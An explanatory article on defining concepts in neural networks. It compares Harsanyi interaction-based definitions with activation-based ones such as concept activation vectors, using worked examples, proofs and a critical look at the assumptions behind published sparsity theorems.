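# Interaction-based and empirical definitions of concepts in neural networks

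## What does it mean to say that a neural network uses a concept?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, which aims to make the predictions of machine-learning models understandable to people. It explains a neural network's prediction in terms of properties a person could name, such as the presence of wheels in a picture of a vehicle, rather than thousands of pixel values. Researchers often write that a network "uses", "encodes" or "has learned" a concept, and they mean at least two different things by it. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University defines a concept as a set of input parts whose joint presence changes the network's output by a computable amount. Researchers in an older line of work search inside the network for a neuron, a direction or a cluster of internal activity that matches something people recognise.

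### The network as a function

A trained network is a fixed function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and a list of d activations is a point in a d-dimensional activation space. One can split the network in two after any layer. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write the split network as f = g ∘ h, where h turns the input into the activations at the split and g turns those activations into the output.

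An image classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, then converts the logits into probabilities. Explanations usually deal with a single number (a scalar), so the researcher has to choose one, such as the logit of one class or the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that class. Log odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log odds of 3 to about 95%. For a language model, p is the probability of a particular next token (a word or part of a word).

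To find out what a part of the input contributes, researchers mask it. They divide the input into variables, such as words, phrases or image patches, and replace some of them with baseline values that represent their absence. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) used each variable's average over the dataset as the baseline for tabular data and some image datasets, and zero for the pixels of handwritten digits. More recent work from the same group, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), masks photographs inside the network by replacing blocks of an early layer's activations with a baseline vector. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible masked inputs, counting the unmasked original, so ten variables give 1,024. The experiments therefore keep n small. From a grid of 25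 blocks, Zhang, Ren and Lou select the ten with the largest average activation and always leave the other 15 visible. Masking can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, list among the problems that can distort tests of explanations.

### A bird classifier with a shortcut

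The Waterbirds dataset is a useful case for comparing the definitions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set holds 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier could therefore label 95% of the training images correctly using only the background.

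Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, repeated the experiment and got 93.6% overall and 74.9% on the worst group. The two averages are not comparable, since Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their frequency in training. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 training images in which bird and background disagree, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%. That is well below the 50% that guessing between two classes would give, and roughly what one would expect of a classifier that relies mostly on the background.

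The water is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. In the standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that depends on such a feature. The rule works on the training data and on new test data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals. They add that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the training images marks the bird as relevant and the lake as irrelevant.

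Comparing accuracy across groups of images reveals a problem with such a classifier, but only if someone has thought to sort the images by background. A concept explanation is supposed to identify the classifier's reliance on water without that hint, or at least confirm a suspected reliance for a given image.

### A concept as a set of input variables

Take a photograph of a gull on a lake and treat it as two input variables, the bird and the water. Suppose a classifier produces the following values (the numbers are invented):

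| Left visible | Log odds of "waterbird" | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 50% |
| bird only | 0.5 | 62% |
| water only | 1.5 | 82% |
| bird and water | 3.0 | 95% |

The bird alone adds 0.5 and the water alone adds 1.5, so together they would add 2.0 if they acted separately. They add 3.0, and the extra 1.0 is the pair's Harsanyi interaction. A set's Harsanyi interaction is the part of the output that appears only when all its variables are present, after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets. By this definition, the classifier uses three concepts for this photograph: {bird}, {water} and {bird, water}. Its dependence on the background is the 1.5 from {water} plus some share of the 1.0 from {bird, water}.

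Li and Zhang give the example "he is a green hand". The words "green" and "hand" together push a language model towards the meaning "beginner". This is an AND interaction because masking either word removes the effect. The group later added OR interactions, whose effect appears when at least one variable in the set is visible. For example, a strip of lake to the left or right of a gull could be enough to produce the effect.

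A concept in this sense doesn't require a label or a collection of example images. Zhang and colleagues stress that the whole network encodes an interaction, whereas other research assigns roles to individual neurons or circuits. The definition starts from one particular input, so experiments must test whether the set that matters in one photograph also matters in another.

### A concept as something in the activations

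The other family of definitions starts at the cut between h and g. In the simplest version, the concept is a single unit of the network. Network dissection, a method from 2017, compares the response of each channel (a group of units that apply the same filter across the image) with masks that people have drawn around labelled things. A channel might turn out to respond mainly where there is water, for example.

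More often the concept is a direction in a layer's activation space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) to represent this direction. To find it, an analyst collects pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the separating plane. If the activations do not separate well, the usual interpretation, as stated in *FastCAV* (2025), is that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept at that layer.

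The analyst would gather pictures of lakes and seas for the bird classifier. If their activations separate well from those of other pictures, the activations carry information about water. The output may still not depend on that information, and using a concept seems to require both. The TCAV score measures this dependence as the share of a class's examples for which a small step along the CAV raises the class output. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tests it by intervention, removing the component along a CAV from each image's activations and measuring how the predictions change. Its datasets include Waterbirds.

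The vector an analyst finds for a concept depends on the example images. Suppose the analyst looks for a "water" vector by training a classifier to separate the Waterbirds training images by background. Of the 1,241 images with water, 85% show a waterbird, compared with fewer than 2% of the 3,554 with land. The classifier may well have learned to detect the birds instead of the water, in which case the vector labelled "water" would represent waterbirds.

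Automated concept discovery extracts directions or clusters from the activations without using labels. A person then looks at representative images and names each direction or cluster. Kůr and colleagues define a concept broadly enough to cover all of these methods, as any function that assigns each input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). An AND interaction has a similar form, since its trigger is 1 when every variable in the set is visible and 0 otherwise. But the trigger is defined on masked versions of a single input, whereas a concept such as "water", as Kůr and colleagues define it, has a value for every possible image.

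### Fidelity, completeness and human alignment

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs. Many papers call it faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors call it "completeness". In the gull example, the three effects 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0 have perfect fidelity, because adding up the ones that apply gives the model's output in all four rows of the table.

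Completeness is a separate measure of how much of the model's output or performance the listed concepts together account for. An explanation that lists only {water}, with its effect of 1.5, is correct about the water but accounts for half of the 3.0.

Human alignment is how well a concept matches something that people recognise and name in the same way. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) requires a human concept and a machine concept with the same name to have the same meaning, so that a person who imagines the dog deleted from a picture can predict how the machine's "dog" will change. It also treats alignment as relative to an observer. For example, an ornithologist may recognise a bill shape that most people have no word for.

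An explanation can easily have some of these properties and lack others. The bird classifier might decide by background alone while an analyst explains its decisions by "webbed feet" and "long bill". People recognise both features, and the activations may even separate pictures that have them from pictures that lack them. The explanation would then have excellent human alignment but be false. It could still look complete. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measures completeness by training a small new network to recover the model's predictions from the concept scores. Bird and background agree in 95% of the training images, so a new network that receives only bird features could recover about 95% of the decisions of a classifier that ignores birds. The error would appear on the 240 images where bird and background disagree.

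Kůr and colleagues formalize the difference. Their fidelity error compares f with a version of the network that sends the activations through the concepts and back, then applies the original g. Their completeness error allows the best possible replacement for g, so it can never exceed the fidelity error and may be much smaller. High fidelity in this sense implies completeness, but the reverse does not hold.

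An explanation can also be faithful to the network without matching any human concept. If a grid divides the gull photograph, one square may hold half a wing and some reeds, and another a ripple and the tip of a tail. The pair can have a large, exactly computed effect yet correspond to nothing people have a name for. *FaCT* (2025) describes a network that expresses every logit as a sum of concept contributions, but notes that this does not guarantee concepts a person can interpret. Because faithful concepts may be hard to interpret, *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) scores readability separately, for example by measuring how similar in meaning the text passages are that activate a concept most strongly.

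Even fidelity alone has no single measure. Two common ones are sufficiency, which measures whether the parts that an explanation singles out are enough to preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which measures whether deleting those parts weakens it. Suppose there is water on both sides of the gull and either side is enough for the classifier. An explanation that singles out the water on the left scores perfectly on sufficiency but zero on comprehensiveness, because the water on the right remains. Shanklin and colleagues show that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and conclude that the choice of measure must be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

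Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, points out that fidelity measures an explanation's agreement with the learned model, not with the structure of the task, so an explanation can be faithful even when the model is wrong. This helps someone looking for shortcuts, because a faithful explanation of the bird classifier has to include its use of the water.

### The dispute over definitions

Zhang's group complains in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) that earlier studies explained networks with manually annotated concepts "without formally defining or proving the concepts in a DNN" (a deep neural network). The studies they cite are network dissection and TCAV.

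This is too strong if taken literally, because a CAV has an exact definition even though the concept it stands for does not. The procedure represents "water" only by a folder of pictures, and a different folder gives a different vector. The construction of a CAV also doesn't ensure that the concepts an analyst tests add up to the network's output. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), an early method of automated discovery, calls a precise definition of a concept "not easy" and instead lists desired properties. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, mean similar things to different people, and resemble one another, and the concept should be necessary for the correct prediction. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) defines a concept only "loosely", as a vector that represents the activations of relevant inputs. Kůr and colleagues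 have since provided some guarantees for discovered concepts by bounding the fidelity error in terms of how well the concepts reconstruct the activations.

Defenders of the empirical methods reply that people have to be able to understand an explanation. Someone who learns that patches 7, 12 and 18 jointly add 1.0 to the score, but can't tell what the three have in common, cannot predict how the classifier will handle a gull in a car park. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* similarly argues that a lack of alignment can severely hamper communication, and that researchers should design and test concept methods with alignment in mind.

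Zhang's group concedes much of this. Ren and colleagues call the definition of a concept an open problem that involves cognitive science and neuroscience, and they set the cognitive part aside. Zhang and colleagues accept that interactions may differ from human intuition and are not the only way to represent what a network computes. Their method also involves human judgement. The gull table was easy to read because someone had already divided the photograph into a bird and a lake. Zhang and colleagues select phrases by hand in their experiments on language models and annotate parts such as the nose and the mouth on face images, and they name the interactions after these phrases and parts.

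Li and Zhang raise a more basic doubt about their own group's definition, that the effects might be merely a mathematical transformation of the output. The doubt is fair, because remainders computed as in the gull table add up to the output for any function, including a network with random weights. The exact sum therefore cannot by itself show that a network has learned a concept. For further evidence, Li and Zhang check whether only a few of the effects are large, whether the same sets recur in other inputs and other networks, and whether a given set consistently favours the same class.

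## How can a concept be defined as an interaction between input variables?

In the gull example, finding the pair's interaction meant subtracting only two single effects. A set of three variables contains three single variables and three pairs, so finding the interaction among all three means subtracting the effects of all six.

Let N be the set of n input variables in one particular input x. For any subset T, let v(x_T) be the network's output when the variables in T are visible and baseline values replace the others. Carrying out all the subtractions for a set S gives the formula that Li and Zhang use for its Harsanyi interaction I(S):

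I(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T)

Here |S| is the number of variables in S, which is the order of the interaction. For a pair, the formula is I(ab) = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅). We add v(∅), the output for the fully masked input, because v(a) and v(b) both include it, so subtracting both removes it one time too many. This correction for double counting is the principle of inclusion and exclusion.

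The formula comes from cooperative game theory, in which players form coalitions and each coalition can obtain a payoff. In 1963 the economist John Harsanyi used it to define a coalition's "dividend", which is its payoff minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions among its members. Li and Zhang treat the input variables as the players and the network's output as the payoff. Mathematicians call the same formula the Möbius transform, and *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) also uses that name.

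### A worked example

Suppose a language model reads "he is a new green hand" and answers whether the man is a beginner. The output v is the log odds of "yes". The input variables are a = "green", b = "hand" and c = "new", and the other words always stay visible. The outputs below are invented.

| Visible words | Output v | Interaction of exactly these words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
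| green | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| hand | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| new | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| green, hand | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| green, new | 0.6 | 0 |
| hand, new | 0.7 | 0 |
| green, hand, new | 2.1 | −0.4 |

For "green" and "hand" the formula gives 2.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.7. For all three words it gives 2.1 − (2.0 + 0.6 + 0.7) + (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5) − 0 = −0.4. The effects add up to 2.1, the output for the unmasked sentence.

To see why these are AND relations, let a, b and c equal 1 when the word is visible and 0 when it is masked. All eight outputs then follow from one expression:

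v = 0.1a + 0.2b + 0.5c + 1.7ab − 0.4abc

The product ab is 1 only if both a and b are 1, like a logical AND. Masking "hand" sets b to 0, so the terms 0.2b, 1.7ab and −0.4abc become 0 and 0.6 remains, as in the table. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes language models, gives a real example in which an interaction between "laws", "of" and "motion" in a physics prompt adds 0.41 to the model's score for the next word "acceleration".

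An ordinary network may have no single unit that computes such an AND. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) introduces a special architecture whose units do. Each unit outputs zero if any variable in its receptive field (the part of the input that can affect it) is masked, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the units. Its interactions can therefore be read from its units in a single run, whereas finding them in an ordinary network requires a separate run for each masked input.

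### Why the effects always match the output

Universal matching is the property that the interactions add up to the output on every masked version of the input, as well as on the original. In symbols, for every subset T of N,

v(x_T) = Σ over all S ⊆ T of I(S)

The proof counts how often each output occurs on the right-hand side. Replacing every I(S) with its definition turns that side into a sum of outputs v(x_L) with plus and minus signs, where L is a subset of T. Each v(x_L) occurs once for every set S that contains L and lies within T, with the sign (−1)^(|S|−|L|).

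Let k = |T| − |L| be the number of variables in T but not in L. One obtains the sets S by adding m of these k variables to L, and there are C(k, m) ways to choose them. The total coefficient of v(x_L) is therefore

Σ from m = 0 to k of C(k, m) · (−1)^m = (1 − 1)^k

This is 0 when k is at least 1 and 1 when k = 0, which happens only if L is T itself. Every term except v(x_T) therefore cancels, which completes the proof. In the worked example, the output for "green" alone appears with a plus sign in I(a) and I(abc) and with a minus sign in I(ab) and I(ac), so it cancels out of the sum for the whole sentence.

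The exact sum holds even for a network with random weights, because the argument does not depend on training or on any property of neural networks. There are 2ⁿ outputs and 2ⁿ effects (counting the empty set), and each list determines the other. Tsai and colleagues state the corresponding fact from game theory, that the AND functions form a basis for all functions of subsets. So only one set of coefficients for the ANDs reproduces all the outputs.

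The outputs depend on choices that the formula leaves open, including the scale used to measure v. Suppose the log odds are 0 with neither of two words present, 2 with either one and 4 with both, so the words don't interact on that scale. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so using probability as the output gives an interaction of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28 in the same model. Universal matching holds on both scales, but the pair is a concept only on the probability scale.

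The choice of baseline value, which replaces a masked input, also matters. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, point out that replacing image regions with zeros or averages can give a network artificial information, such as black or grey dots. For text, they replace each masked word with a fixed stand-in token and maintain that this introduces no such artefacts. That seems optimistic, because for many of the Qwen models they tested, the stand-in token also marks the end of a text and would seldom have appeared in the middle of a question in the training data.

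### Redundancy and OR interactions

In the worked example, "new" adds 0.5 on its own or with just one of "green" and "hand", but only 0.1 when both are present. The difference is the interaction of −0.4, which is negative because the phrase "green hand" and the word "new" are partly redundant evidence for the same answer.

Words that oppose each other can also produce a negative interaction. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, expect a sentiment model to show an interaction between "not" and "good", and write that a network without one needs fixing. If "good" scores 1, "not" scores 0 and "not good" scores −1, the interaction is −2. An analyst has to check the outputs to see whether a word is redundant or reverses the meaning, because the sign is negative in both cases.

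AND interactions describe redundancy correctly but need many terms to do so. Qin and colleagues give the example "The service was terrible and the food was awful", where either "terrible" or "awful" can be enough for a negative verdict. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of the two words is visible and 0 otherwise. The AND effects are then 1 for each word alone and −1 for the pair. If any one of five words were enough, there would be 31 AND effects, each 1 or −1. A single OR interaction with an effect of 1 describes the score in either case.

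The OR formula closely resembles the AND formula. For a part of the output that the analyst wants to explain by ORs, call it v_or, the effect is

I_or(S) = −Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v_or(x_{N∖T})

where N∖T means that the variables in T are masked and all others visible. Qin and colleagues show that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the two states exchanged and the sign reversed. This makes sense, because "at least one is visible" is the opposite of "all are masked".

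It also shows, without a new calculation, that the OR effects match the output. Assume v_or is 0 for the fully masked input. By the matching property just proved, the OR effects of all sets containing only masked variables add up to −v_or(x_T), and the OR effects of all sets add up to 0. The remaining sets each have at least one visible member, so their effects add up to 0 − (−v_or(x_T)) = v_or(x_T).

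### Extracting AND and OR interactions from a network

An analyst doesn't know in advance which part of an output to explain by ANDs and which by ORs. Li and Zhang's solution was to let an optimiser decide. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues set out the procedure in these steps:

1. Run the network on all 2ⁿ masked inputs and record each output v(x_L).
2. Split each output into an AND part, 0.5·v(x_L) + γ_L, and an OR part, 0.5·v(x_L) − γ_L. There is one adjustable number γ_L for each masked input.
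3. Compute the AND effects from the AND parts and the OR effects from the OR parts.
4. Add up the absolute values of all the effects. Adjust the numbers γ_L to make this total smaller, and repeat from step 2 until it stops falling.
5. Keep the salient interactions, those whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold, and discard the rest.

The two parts add up to v(x_L) for any value of γ_L, so the optimiser can move effects between ANDs and ORs without affecting the match. The analyst wants to minimise the number of interactions, and the total in step 4 is a proxy for that number. It follows the LASSO, a statistical method that penalises absolute values because this tends to push many small quantities to exactly zero.

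In practice, step 2 allows for small errors in the outputs. An interaction of order k is a sum of 2^k outputs, so these errors can accumulate. In the three-word example, errors of 0.02 in the outputs could shift I(abc) by at most 0.16, but they could shift an interaction of ten variables by more than 20. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues therefore let the optimiser change each output by up to 1% of |v(x) − v(x_∅)| before the split. Zhang, Ren and Lou state the whole task as one optimisation problem, which minimises the sum of absolute effects while keeping the error on every masked input to at most 2% of the average difference between unmasked and fully masked outputs.

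The threshold in step 5 affects how many concepts the network appears to use. Li and Zhang set it at 5% of the largest effect for the input. Qin and colleagues first rescale the effects so that the largest is 1 and the smallest is 0, then set the threshold at 0.1. In the worked example, the first rule keeps the AND effect of 0.1 for "green", and the second drops it.

Once some interactions are dropped, the list no longer reproduces the network's output exactly, so its accuracy needs to be tested. With ten input variables, there are 2,048 possible AND and OR effects. Zhang, Ren and Lou kept the 100 largest and added a constant to compensate on average for the rest. Averaged over the networks they tested, the shortened list and constant accounted for about 99.7% of the variation in output across the masked inputs.

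Adding ORs has a cost in uniqueness. The AND effects in the worked example have a total absolute value of 2.9, and with exact matching no split into ANDs and ORs achieves a lower total. But other splits achieve the same one. For example:

- AND effects of 0.1 for "green", 0.2 for "hand", 0.1 for "new" and 1.3 for "green" with "hand"
- OR effects of 0.4 for "green" or "new", 0.4 for "hand" or "new", and −0.4 for any of the three

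This list also reproduces all eight outputs. The phrase "green hand" is worth 1.7 in the first explanation and 1.3 in the second, and both explanations score equally well on the objective. Minimizing the objective therefore doesn't always determine how strong a concept is, although the AND effects on their own are unique.

OR interactions don't help here because they join single variables, and the redundancy is between a word and a phrase. If the analyst treats "green hand" as one variable, the total can fall to 2.1, for instance with 1.6 for "green hand", 0.1 for "new" and 0.4 for an OR between them. No explanation can have a lower total, since the effects must add up to 2.1. How the analyst divides the sentence into variables therefore affects how simple the network's reasoning looks.

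### From interactions to Shapley values

Many users want one number per input variable rather than a list of sets. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which also comes from cooperative game theory. If the variables are revealed one at a time, a variable's Shapley value is the change in output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

The Harsanyi interactions give these averages directly. An AND effect enters the output when the last member of its set appears, so that member receives all of it. In a random order every member is equally likely to come last. Each interaction is therefore split equally among its members, a result that Chen and colleagues attribute to Harsanyi's 1963 work. In the example:

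- "green" receives 0.1 + 1.7/2 − 0.4/3, or about 0.82
- "hand" receives 0.2 + 1.7/2 − 0.4/3, or about 0.92
- "new" receives 0.5 − 0.4/3, or about 0.37

The three values add up to 2.1, but they no longer show that "green" and "hand" work as a phrase. A model that added 0.82, 0.92 and 0.37 for the three words would have the same Shapley values. Masking "hand" in that model would lower the output from 2.1 to about 1.18. In the actual model the output falls to 0.6, because "green" contributes almost nothing without "hand". The values also don't show the redundancy of "new", because they average its effect, which is sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 0.1.

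Other methods that score single variables lose information for the same reason. Li and Zhang cite their group's proof that 14 attribution methods, which assign each input variable a share of the output, all amount to different rules for dividing interaction effects among variables.

### Rival interaction indices

Reporting interactions only up to some order, such as single words and pairs, is a compromise between reporting one number per variable and one per subset. The problem is how to handle the effects of larger sets. If the analyst omits the −0.4 in the example, the remaining effects match seven of the eight outputs exactly but give 2.5 instead of 2.1 for the full sentence, which is the input the analyst wanted to explain.

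Four conditions determine the Shapley value uniquely. The values must add up to the output's change from the fully masked to the full input (efficiency), be equal for interchangeable variables (symmetry), be zero for a variable without influence (dummy), and add when two functions are added (linearity). Tsai and colleagues note that the same conditions, extended to sets, no longer determine a unique index. An older proposal, the Shapley interaction index, does not satisfy efficiency. In the example, its values for single words and pairs add up to 3.2.

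Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and add the condition that effects of larger sets must not change the values of sets below the chosen maximum order. Their Shapley-Taylor index again makes the variables visible in random order. For a pair such as "green" and "hand", it averages their joint effect given the words that appeared before both. In a third of the orders, "new" comes first and the joint effect is 1.3. In the others it is 1.7, so the average is about 1.57. This splits the three-word effect of −0.4 equally among the three pairs.

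Tsai and colleagues object that this condition unduly favours sets of the maximum order. Their alternative, Faith-Shap, chooses the values whose sums best approximate the network's outputs over all masked inputs, by weighted least squares, while exactly matching its outputs on the fully masked and unmasked inputs. In this example, it gives −0.2 to each pair and returns about 0.07 to each single word.

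| Set | Harsanyi | Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | Faith-Shap, up to pairs | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| green | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| hand | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| new | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| green, hand | 1.70 | 1.57 | 1.50 | – |
| green, new | 0 | −0.13 | −0.20 | – |
| hand, new | 0 | −0.13 | −0.20 | – |
| all three | −0.40 | – | – | – |

Each of the last three columns adds up to 2.1, apart from rounding. The Shapley-Taylor values reproduce the outputs for single words exactly but fall short by 0.13 for every pair. Faith-Shap is off by 0.07 for every single word and every pair, which gives half the total squared error of Shapley-Taylor. The better choice depends on whether the analyst cares more about matching the single-word outputs exactly or about being close for both single words and pairs. Both methods give "green" and "new" a negative interaction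 that they don't have when "hand" is masked, because a list that stops at pairs has no three-word term to represent the redundancy.

The disagreement disappears if the maximum order is n. Both indices then equal the Harsanyi interactions, since there are no larger sets whose effects must be divided. Zhang's group reports every set separately, so it doesn't need a rule for dividing effects. For ten variables, that means up to 1,023 AND effects instead of the 55 for single variables and pairs. Such a list is readable only if most of the effects are close to zero. The algebra doesn't ensure this, but the group proves it in its sparsity theorems under further assumptions about the network.

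## What do the theorems about interactions guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Zhang's group makes three claims about interactions that need different kinds of support. Universal matching is an identity that holds for any function of the masked inputs, trained or random. Sparsity means that only a few of the possible interactions have effects that matter. This is false for some functions, so a proof of sparsity has to assume something about the network. The third claim, that a salient interaction is a concept, is an interpretation that no theorem about sums of outputs could prove.

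The group's papers sometimes don't distinguish the identity from the sparsity result. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "universal matching theorem" both for the exact sum of all the effects and for the claim that a few salient ones give approximately the same outputs, although only the exact sum holds for every network.

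### The first sparsity theorem

Ren and colleagues work with the average output at each level of masking. Let ū(m) be the average of v(x_T) − v(x_∅) over all masked inputs with exactly m visible variables. With ten variables, for example, ū(3) is an average over 120 masked inputs. The theorem has three stated assumptions:

- Limited order: no set of more than q variables has an interaction, where q is smaller than n.
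- Monotonicity: ū(m) never falls as m rises, so on average the network becomes more confident as more of the input becomes visible.
- Limited loss under masking: ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m, for some positive constant p. If p is 1, showing half as many variables preserves at least half of the average output. If p is 2, it preserves at least a quarter.

Ren and colleagues defend the limit on order by pointing out that an AND among 100 variables would disappear if any one of them were masked, and that such a complex pattern would usually come from overfitting (learning accidents of the training data). They defend the other two assumptions by pointing out that networks often have to classify partly hidden objects.

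In the "green hand" example, ū(1), ū(2) and ū(3) rise from about 0.27 to 1.1 to 2.1. The limit on loss holds if p is at least about 2.05, but the limit on order fails because all three words interact.

The proof starts from A(k), the sum of the effects of all sets of order k, with their signs. If one picks m of the n variables at random, they include a given set of order k with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k). Universal matching then gives

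ū(m) = Σ from k = 1 to q of [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A(k)

For two visible words in the example, this is (2/3) · 0.8 + (1/3) · 1.7 = 1.1, as it should be. The assumptions about averages keep ū(m) between 0 and m^p · ū(1), which restricts how large the sums A(k) can be. Ren and colleagues then turn this restriction into a limit on R(k), the number of order-k interactions whose absolute effect is at least a threshold τ:

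R(k) ≤ ū(1) · |λ(k) · n^(p+δ) + lower powers of n| / (τ · |η(k)|)

Here ū(1) sets the scale of the outputs, and λ(k) is a number between −1 and 1. The exponent p comes from the limit on loss under masking. The correction δ is bounded, but the bound can be large if a certain weighted sum of the λ(k) is close to zero. η(k) is the sum of the order-k effects divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 or −1 if all the effects have the same sign and 0 if the positive and negative effects cancel.

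The theorem matters because a power of n grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Thirty variables have about a billion possible sets, whereas 30^1.5 is about 164. Ren and colleagues measured p at around 0.9 to 1.5 in language models. A later paper from the group, *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point* (2024), shortens the result to "on the order of n^κ/τ" salient interactions, with κ measured at 0.9 to 1.2. This version omits η, the most important quantity in the original formula.

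### The check on three language models

Ren and colleagues tested the theorem on three open language models from 2022 and 2023. They took sentences from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, chose ten meaningful words in each as the input variables, and left the other words visible. The output was the log odds of the next word. They used Li and Zhang's threshold for salient interactions, 5% of the largest effect.

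| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences that satisfy monotonicity | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient interactions in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient interactions in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Salient interactions up to order 9, compared with the bound | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The average counts are small compared with the 1,024 possible sets. Even the sentences that violate monotonicity have fairly few salient interactions, so monotonicity isn't necessary for sparsity.

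However, Ren and colleagues filtered the sentences they tested. They discarded those for which the model predicted a word such as "the", and those for which the ten chosen words together raised the log odds by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. When the chosen words clearly support the prediction, confidence is likely to rise as they become visible.

The measured counts are themselves evidence for sparsity, but comparing them with the bound adds little, because they could not have exceeded it. By the definition of η(k), dividing |A(k)| by |η(k)| gives the total absolute effect of all the order-k interactions, so the bound is this total divided by τ. In any list of numbers, the number of entries with absolute value τ or more can't exceed the sum of the absolute values divided by τ.

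The limit on order also restricts little in this test. Ren and colleagues set q to 9, which excludes only the set of all ten words.

### The missing condition on cancellation

The paper's abstract lists three conditions and states that a network meeting them will encode relatively few interactions, but the theorem also requires that η(k) not be too small.

An invented function with ten variables shows why. Each variable adds 1 on its own, and each of the 912 sets of three to seven variables has an effect of either 1 or −1, with equally many of each sign at every order. The effects of these sets cancel in the averages, so ū(m) = m, a straight line. The function satisfies all three assumptions, with q = 7 and p = 1, yet it has 922 interactions of the same size. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because for orders three to seven both A(k) and η(k) are 0, so the bound is 0 divided by 0, which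 is undefined and sets no limit.

Ren and colleagues treat such cancellation as an extreme case and point out that the bound remains useful as long as η(k) isn't exponentially small. Trained networks may well meet this requirement, but it is a fourth condition. Ren and colleagues also maintain that the theory guarantees sparsity on common tasks without anyone having to compute the interactions. A few random masked inputs at each level are enough to estimate the averages ū(m), but these averages don't determine η, which depends on the individual effects.

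### The 2026 version

Zhang and colleagues published a revised theorem in August 2026. It covers OR as well as AND interactions and drops the limit on order. Monotonicity remains. A smoothness criterion replaces the limit on loss under masking:

|v̄(k+2) − 2·v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

Here v̄(k) is the average output with k visible variables, scaled so that the fully masked input gives 0 and the unmasked input gives less than 1. The expression between the bars is the change in the average gain from one step of unmasking to the next, and C is a constant. Smoothness therefore rules out sudden jumps in the average output.

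The bound on the number of salient interactions is now

U = M/(ηε)

The tolerance ε is both the largest error allowed on any masked input and the threshold for calling an interaction salient. M is based on the sums of the signed effects at each order, taken separately for ANDs and ORs. It is the smallest total of the absolute values of these sums that reproduces the average outputs to within ε. Dividing by η allows for effects that cancel within an order, and dividing by ε turns the total size into a count.

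Zhang and colleagues estimated an upper limit for M from random samples instead of deriving a maximum. For each combination of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 random curves of average outputs, using only curves that satisfy the two criteria, and reported the 95th percentile of the results. This describes typical curves rather than the worst case, and random curves may not resemble those of trained networks.

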